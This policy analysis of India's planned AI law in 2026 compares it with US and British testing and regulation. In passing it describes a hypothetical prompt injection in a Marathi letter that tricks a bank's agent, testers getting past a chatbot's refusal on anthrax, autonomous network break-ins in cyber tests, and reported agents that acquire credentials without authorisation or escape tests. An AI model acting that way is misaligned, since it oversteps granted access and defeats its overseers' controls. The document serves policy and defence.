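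Vaishnaw was more definite on 8 October. At the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, he promised the consultation paper within a month and said it would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", as Aryan (2026) reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*. He also said he would "request the department" to write it, although Krishnan had announced three months earlier that drafting would begin. Either the drafting had not got far or this was a separate paper.

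He made his remark about the threshold on 23 October, at a summit in New Delhi. By then, he was promising the paper in the "coming weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI rapidly, but set out no duties for them, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

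### A missed deadline

By 6 December, the consultation paper was four weeks late. MeitY attributed this to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

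That announcement cannot explain why MeitY missed a deadline in early November unless officials knew about the findings in advance. Ordinary slowness may have contributed, since the government's second paper on AI and copyright was also months late.

If MeitY's explanation is sincere, the ministry now thinks the law should deal with what frontier models can do, as well as with deepfakes. But waiting is a poor way to handle fast progress, because newer models will keep coming out. A consultation paper can leave questions open, and Parliament could write into the law who has to test a model and let MeitY update the list of dangerous capabilities through rules.

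### What Vaishnaw wants in the paper

*AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026), a report on the 8 October speech, gives the fullest account of the paper's planned contents. The right-hand column below is an estimate of who could do most about each subject.

| Subject | What Vaishnaw said | Who could do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in the use of AI | The "most important point" | Deployers, and developers where the model is at fault |
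| Deepfakes | A "nuisance" that people find harder and harder to recognise | Social media platforms and makers of image and video tools |
| Cybersecurity | Mainly the industry's responsibility | Software makers, their customers and frontier developers |
| Psychological disorders | Mainly the industry's responsibility | Developers of chatbots |
| Skills | No section of society should be left behind | Government and employers |

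Vaishnaw did not define psychological disorders. He presumably meant harm to chatbot users, such as dependence or worsening delusions. An Indian start-up that builds a counselling app on an American model can limit session length and display a helpline number, but it may not be able to retrain a model that agrees with whatever a distressed user types. A serious rule on psychological harm could therefore apply to the model's developer, even though such harm has little to do with cyberattack or loss of control.

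A law can do less about skills, which depend mostly on money and teachers. The IndiaAI Mission already has a budget for them.

### Would frontier developers have duties?

In these statements, neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan proposed requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, share the results or delay a release.

Krishnan came closest in July, when he called for "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow". "Must" suggests binding duties, but "platforms" is as vague as it was in the March 2024 advisory and could mean a social network, a chatbot service or a model's developer. IANS also wrote that policymakers were working on a framework for the risks of frontier models, though this was the agency's description, not a quotation.

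Vaishnaw's main statement about companies was that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility". IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) connects this to cyberattacks and deepfakes. His statement could mean that the law will impose duties on companies, or that the government will leave the work to them, as the Governance Guidelines mostly do.

On 23 October, he urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating AI. Such an agreement might lead to tests of frontier models, but other governments would have to enforce it on the leading laboratories.

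A new law could at least settle whom the existing rules cover. In the parliamentary session that began in July, the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries under the Information Technology Act. Jitin Prasada replied that it depended on the service and what the AI system did. Developers cannot tell from that answer which duties they have. A single definition in the new law would help more than another set of principles.

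MeitY is much more forceful with companies that are clearly intermediaries. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June, the ministry told the company to hold back the feature in India, fearing that criminals would misuse it. Nadkarni reports that WhatsApp had three days to explain why it should not face regulatory action. Some people asked whether the ministry was using the threat of lost legal protection to make companies seek its approval before launching products. If the new law made frontier developers intermediaries, MeitY could try to hold back a new model in the same way. That would restore something like the permission clause of March 2024, with a stronger legal basis.

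#### Pressure through buyers

Other measures would affect developers only through their customers. On 9 November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. This would protect those sectors from another cut-off like the one in June, but it would not require anyone to test the Indian models. Applying it to cyber defence would also be awkward, since CERT-In had gained access to Claude Mythos only days earlier.

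The Reserve Bank's approach is more promising. On 24 June, it published draft guidance on model risk that covers AI systems and models from outside suppliers. Under such rules, the bank in Pune would probably have to ask its American developer for test results. A developer may refuse one bank, but it has a reason to answer if it wants to sell to the whole Indian banking industry.

The government could do something similar as a customer. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that the government would choose a panel of companies and start-ups that could bid for public AI projects. Without waiting for a law, MeitY could make published safety tests a condition of joining the panel.

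### Three hours to remove a deepfake

Vaishnaw wants to base a "techno-legal" framework on the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He argued that AI "cannot be regulated by law alone". India's rules on synthetic media (audio, images and video that AI has created or altered) are the clearest example of this approach.

In February 2026, the government added these rules to its existing rules for online platforms. They apply to synthetic media that appear real or authentic, and exclude routine editing, changes that improve accessibility, and good-faith educational or design work. For example, they cover a fake video of a minister but not a wedding photograph with corrected colours. If a court or a competent authority flags AI-generated content, the platform has three hours to take it down.

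For the technical part, the government has proposed a clear label that stays visible throughout a video. Unlike a label shown only in the first two seconds, it would remain when someone shares a clip from the middle, although a determined person could still crop or blur it.

Suppose someone uploads a fake video at 9 a.m. in which the Pune bank's chief executive tells customers to move their savings to a "safe" account. The bank notices at noon, and an authority flags the video at 5 p.m. The platform meets the deadline if it removes the video by 8 p.m., 11 hours after the upload. If the audience doubles every hour, it grows eightfold between the flag and the deadline. The government could shorten the deadline further, but faster detection and flagging would save more time.

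Victims have had the same problem. On 5 August, the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked Nitin Gadkari, a government minister, to wrongdoing over an ethanol programme. According to Nadkarni, the court also asked why platforms had no effective way of dealing with clearly abusive material unless the victim went to court. Most victims of deepfakes cannot hire a lawyer as quickly as a minister can.

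### Could similar tools stop an AI agent or a hacker?

The synthetic media rules would not help, since they cover only audio, images and video. But the techno-legal approach includes tools other than labels, such as the consent tokens for sharing financial data.

The Pune bank could use a similar digital permit for its AI agent. When a customer logs in, the bank's system issues a permit that names her account and a few allowed actions. The agent must present this permit whenever it requests a record from the database. If the letter in Marathi tricks the agent into requesting other people's details, the database rejects the request because the permit covers only her account. This protects the bank even though the model can still be tricked, and the security team learns of the attack from the rejected request.

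Permits of this kind would be a good subject for the consultation paper. They would limit the damage from most misbehaving agents, including those that no attacker has tricked, but would fail against an agent that could steal another permit or break the software that checks permits. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI's September disclosures included a case of a model acquiring credentials without authorisation. The bank would have to test the permit system against capable models.

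Criminals are a harder problem because their agents would ignore the permit system. A law could require a developer to detect users who carry out cyberattacks through its online service and block their accounts. That would not work if a criminal downloaded a model and ran it on a private computer.

On 3 July, Krishnan described two other cases that show where such rules work. The government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people misused them to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, also reports that Krishnan complained that many providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, serve Indians from abroad without registering in India. The government could act against the apps because two companies control most app downloads. Open-weight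 models are more like the private networks, since people can get them from many places.

Someone has to test an unreleased model to find out whether it can break into banking software, because no permit or label would show this. Even a very good techno-legal law would therefore need evaluators.

### What changed the government's mind?

EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not explain what had prompted the change. Officials were already saying in April 2026, before the events of the summer, that the new governance group would probably push for a legal framework. The government had also been planning to replace the Information Technology Act since 2023, and Nadkarni suggests that the AI law could become part of that work.

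Cyber risk was probably the main reason an old plan became urgent. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Vaishnaw chaired the meeting with worried bankers the same month. The Reserve Bank ordered banks to assess their defences in early June, around the time Vaishnaw told PTI that India needed a new law. In July, Krishnan spoke of "AI and cybersecurity" before saying, "We may need to make a new law." He was at a cybersecurity event, so he had reason to stress the subject. But Moneycontrol's *AI की बढ़ती ताकत के बीच सरकार अब बड़ा कदम* (2026), a Hindi report on the same remarks, also linked them to the growing power of AI. MeitY gave a similar reason for the delay in December.

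Figures published later that summer suggest the concern was justified. According to Nadkarni, IBM classed 26% of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated. The attackers may not have needed frontier models, however, and IBM has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells security products.

Concern about deepfakes explains the contents of the paper better than it explains the decision to write a law. Vaishnaw discussed deepfakes at length on 8 October, and courts in Delhi, Mumbai and Madurai dealt with cases in July and August. But the binding rules on synthetic media were only four months old when Vaishnaw first called for new legislation, and Krishnan thought existing law had been adequate for dealing with deepfakes so far.

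American policy cannot have started the change, because the export order that cut off Anthropic's newest models came on 12 June, three days after Vaishnaw's interview. (Nadkarni dates the interview to 11 June, still before the order.) The order did give Krishnan a useful argument, because critics could no longer say that India would be regulating frontier AI while the United States left it unregulated.

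The agent incidents came too late to explain the statements in June and July, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. They may have hardened Vaishnaw's position in October. CERT-In warned about stray agents on 15 October, eight days before he spoke of a threshold. The timing is the only evidence that the incidents influenced him, and ministry officials had said in September that existing reporting rules already covered such incidents.

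## India's priorities beside those of the United States and Britain

Any Indian AI law will apply largely to models that American companies have built and that British officials may have tested before release. Unlike India's government, the American and British governments both examine unreleased frontier models, but they have no shared position for India to join or reject. The White House opposes strong regulation, yet it has cut off foreigners' access to certain models. Three American states have passed their own laws for frontier developers. Britain has put its money into a research institute that needs companies' cooperation to get access to their models.

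The three countries stood as follows in early December 2026.

| | India | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks put first | Cyberattack, deepfakes, fraud, loss of access to foreign models | Cyberattack, misuse and other threats to national security | Cyberattack, other severe misuse, loss of control |
| Who tests models | A planned institute that has published no model test | A federal centre with access before release | The AI Security Institute, with access before release |
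| Legal duties on developers | None specific to frontier models, though some cyber incidents must be reported | State laws on safety plans, incident reports and audits | Access to models rests on cooperation |
| Public money and staff | ₹20.46 crore (about $2.3 million) over five years for the safety pillar | Less than Britain, by the British institute's account | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff |
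| Pace of development | No pause in Indian research | Stay in the lead, but restrict some models | Test new models and tell organisations to prepare |

### Cyberattack is on every list

India's priorities include both severe and everyday risks. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), which reports the views of Indian industry experts, lists the top concerns as large-scale cyberattacks, election interference and attacks on critical infrastructure, alongside deepfakes, fraud and privacy breaches. It does not include biological weapons or loss of control among them.

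The American list is narrower. The federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The last category is broad enough to include loss of control, but the centre does not emphasize it in its public description.

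Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the widest research agenda of the three on loss of control. It studies alignment (whether systems behave as intended), ways to oversee systems that might not, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. The United States and Britain both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, but the British institute still works on it.

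AISI also tests for biological misuse. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused to list the ingredients, they turned to a custom algorithm.

### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

AISI's latest cyber evaluation is an example of what such an institute does. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

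AISI built the test in five months with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's counterpart to CERT-In, reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI then let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release and with its cyber safeguards turned off.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
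|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

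The model got in on all 12 runs, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who fails can pay another $168 and try again.

The test conditions favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards applied in public use. A criminal with an ordinary ChatGPT account would therefore have a harder time, at least until someone found a way past the safeguards or an open-weight model became as capable.

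The test did not stop OpenAI from launching GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week. OpenAI itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's results support that rating. AISI published those results on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. It describes its role as informing governments and helping companies make safety decisions, and mentions no power to delay a release.

India could copy more of this than its budget suggests. At the median cost, 12 runs come to about $2,000, so nearly all the money goes to paying the people who design the network and interpret the results. CERT-In and a couple of the IITs could build a range with the same core banking software and payment links as an Indian bank, and attack it with a model already on sale, though the model's safeguards would be on.

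### An American rulebook that nobody can read

The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre evaluate their most advanced models before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before their public release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

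The leading AI companies settled the framework with officials at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had kept the text private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the text and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release the text.

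The US system is also not entirely voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's title calls the result "de facto" licensing, which is fair because a company may decline to cooperate but the government can still stop its product.

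The American framework shares a weakness with MeitY's advisory of March 2024. The US government has real testers and much firmer legal power than MeitY had, but a small developer that wasn't at the August meeting can't look up what it has to show, just as Indian companies couldn't in 2024. Because the framework document is secret, Indian officials also can't tell how it treats foreign customers, which is what they most want to know.

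American officials had earlier promised to supply allies with "sovereign" AI technology. At the New Delhi summit in February, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, spoke of rejecting global governance "for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In India, however, a sovereign model is one built at home to reduce dependence on foreign companies. The June withdrawal showed why the two meanings are hard to reconcile.

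### What three American states require

American states impose the strongest legal duties on frontier developers in any of the three countries. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the California and New York laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois law.

| State | In force from | Main duties on large frontier developers |
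|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt the company more.

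CERT-In's six-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than New York's 72 hours or California's 15 days, but the rules apply to different events. CERT-In requires reports of breaches of computer systems, regardless of who is at fault. The state laws concern the safety of the developer's own models, which Indian law mostly does not cover.

The bank in Pune would benefit somewhat from these laws even if India did nothing. It could read its supplier's published framework before signing a contract and ask about anything missing from it. It would learn less from the incident reports, since a developer sends those to American officials, who have no obvious duty to pass them on to CERT-In. The Illinois audits could be the most useful to a foreign customer if the developer shares the results with its buyers, and from 2028 an Indian bank could ask for that in its contract.

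Britain has instead relied on voluntary cooperation. AISI attributes its access to unreleased models to "close collaborations with AI companies". Such cooperation can give testers more access than a legal duty would, because a company may show a tester it trusts things that no statute covers. But the company can end the cooperation whenever it decides the tests are too burdensome.

### Ten days of British spending

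Britain's AISI has a budget of £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission's safety pillar in about ten days. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing and can mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

Salaries are lower in India, so the difference in staff that each budget could support is smaller than the difference in money.

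An August 2026 recruitment notice from AISI, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, describes the institute as the world's largest and best-funded team dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks. Employers sometimes exaggerate in job advertisements, but if this one is accurate, the American centre has less money for this work, even though it is much closer to the companies it tests.

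British and American spending are both atypical. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that members of the international network of safety institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. That average would be a more realistic goal for India than the British figure, though it would still be about 20 times what the safety pillar gets in a year.

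### Three answers to the call to slow down

Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The heads of several of the largest American developers had already backed a slowdown. The American government therefore disagrees with much of its own industry about the pace of AI development.

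On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal monitoring of their models, dedicated oversight teams, independent external audits and board supervision, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). They will also meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the reported terms limits how fast they develop new models. Business Standard's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) traces the approach to a voluntary agreement under President Biden and raises the question of whether self-regulation can keep up.

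Britain's response to the Zero Energy results focused on defence, with the National Cyber Security Centre telling organisations to reassess their resilience at once. Indian officials responded similarly in April, when they learned of Mythos and called in the banks. Both countries have treated the speed of frontier development as outside their control and have tried to get their defenders ready in time. India has more explicitly refused to slow its own research, a position that is easier to take because that research is about a year behind the frontier.

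### Why the three countries differ

Geography explains much of this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, so the Commerce Department can send any of them an order, and California can pass a law that applies where many of their engineers work. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Britain has gained access to models mainly because AISI gives developers expert tests that they would otherwise have to arrange themselves.

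India can use the Reserve Bank and CERT-In to impose requirements on companies that use the models. Its main leverage over a developer in San Francisco is its market, but that leverage is weaker than the number of ChatGPT users in India suggests. Many of them pay little or nothing, so OpenAI would lose less revenue from a dispute with India than from one with a smaller, richer country.

Many governments outside the rich world have little leverage over foreign suppliers. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed AI policy in 135 countries. Where a country had an active framework on a subject, it was binding in 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the Global North. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation argues that Southern governments lack bargaining power, not legal skill, because "they must regulate technologies they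 depend on and cannot yet replace".

Dhar's explanation fits India's trouble with frontier developers better than the rest of Indian policy. Limited bargaining power did not stop India from requiring labels on synthetic media in February 2026, a few months after the index's data ended. Dependence explains why India finds it hard to regulate OpenAI, but not why it has asked so little of Sarvam, whose computing it subsidises.

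The harms that people already report also shape India's priorities. Indian ministers hear about deepfakes from colleagues who have been depicted in them and about fraud from constituents who have lost their savings, but nobody has yet complained to them about a model's hacking ability. Britons and Americans also suffer from deepfakes and fraud, but their governments can leave those problems to other bodies while a specialist institute works on frontier AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a British government study that found 524 firms supplying AI assurance (checks on whether AI systems work and comply with rules), with more than 12,500 employees. India has far fewer people doing this work, so the same few officials and professors are asked about caste bias, cloned voices and runaway AI agents.

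### Should India copy the White House accord?

Indian industry experts argued in early October that India should not simply copy the accord. Srikanth Velamakanni, the chair of Nasscom, called it largely a push for frontier companies to police themselves, in contrast to the European Union's binding rules and China's state-directed control. He thought India could make its own commitment as a step towards a global understanding of AI safety. He wanted to prevent the worst outcomes without denying Indians and others in the Global South access to frontier models.

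Amit Khanna, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, pointed out that India mostly builds applications. An Indian commitment should therefore ensure that AI works reliably in local languages and that companies do not take advantage of people who know little about AI.

The experts' specific proposals often included the measures they were declining to copy. Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research wanted testing before deployment, independent audits, reports of serious problems, and named people responsible for risks. The American accord has close equivalents to at least the audits and the named responsibility. The main disagreements are about who should sign, which harms to include, and whether a promise is enough.

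Velamakanni called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient" and wanted binding rules on matters such as transparency. He cited medicines and aviation as industries where competent regulators had improved safety without stopping innovation. His position is notable because he heads a trade body whose members would have to follow the rules. India still has much work to do to regulate AI this way, because aviation regulators employ people who can take an engine apart, and India does not yet have their equivalent for AI models.

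Ganesh Gopalan, the chief executive of Gnani, said global frontier models should be subject to the same rules as Indian ones. Gnani would gain from this because it competes with those models for customers, but the principle is sound. Common rules would also fix the main defect of a purely domestic pact. If only Infosys, Sarvam and Gnani signed, they could not change what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

Identical duties could be hard on small firms, however. A revenue threshold like New York's could avoid this. A rule for any developer with annual revenue above $500 million would formally treat Indian and foreign companies alike, but it would apply to the largest American companies long before it applied to a start-up in Bengaluru. It would also need a test based on capability to cover small companies with dangerous models.

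### Do safety institutes neglect the Global South?

Several researchers go further than the Indian experts and argue that the institutions themselves focus on the wrong systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard of Eticas, which audits AI systems, counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in the past decade of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia. They argue that safety institutes will not fill the gap because governments designed them to study frontier models, and none is responsible for checking whether a welfare algorithm is rejecting the wrong families.

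For India, they found three academic audits, all of commercial face or speech recognition services. Each found that the services performed much worse on Indian faces or voices. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the state of Telangana uses to match people's records across databases, but could not get access. Even if the IndiaAI Safety Institute had existed then, its mandate would not have let it demand access.

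Adams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their survey of governments: officials treat AI safety as a technical problem and do too little about harm to people. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that this neglect results from the power of Western states and companies, which dominate the making of rules and standards, so that poorer countries have to adopt systems and norms designed for other places. India complicates this argument because Okolo and Raji themselves list it among the countries building serious AI capabilities, and it has hosted a global summit at which it largely set the agenda.

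AISI tests leading systems both before and after launch, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate their criticism when they write that the institutes do no monitoring after deployment. AISI also studies how AI can influence people. Eticas would gain work if funders paid for more audits, as the paper recommends. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard are right on the central point, because testing a released chatbot for hacking skills does not show how a hospital in Lucknow is using it.

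Frontier testing matters to India as well as to rich countries. A model broke Zero Energy's defences for $168, and a bank in Pune with similar defences would cost no more to attack than one in Leeds. An agent that escapes from a test in California can get into vulnerable computers in any country. OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations about its agents, and the victims had nothing in common except computers that the agents could reach.

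British tests therefore protect Indians somewhat, but less than they protect the British. AISI says it informs policymakers in Britain and "allied governments", and India may not be among the first it tells. If CERT-In had to wait for the public results in this case, it learned what GPT-6.2 Astra could do about two weeks after anyone could subscribe to it. Testing the model in English on a British-designed network also wouldn't reveal a safeguard that fails in Marathi.

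Work on local harms and work on frontier risks can also uncover the same faults. In one assessment, Eticas examined whether farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar could rely on a system that gives them farming advice. The system's developers had taken care over accuracy, with human review of sensitive topics. But they had no plan for responding to an AI incident and no structured defence against prompt injection, the same kind of weakness that the Marathi letter exploited at the bank in Pune.
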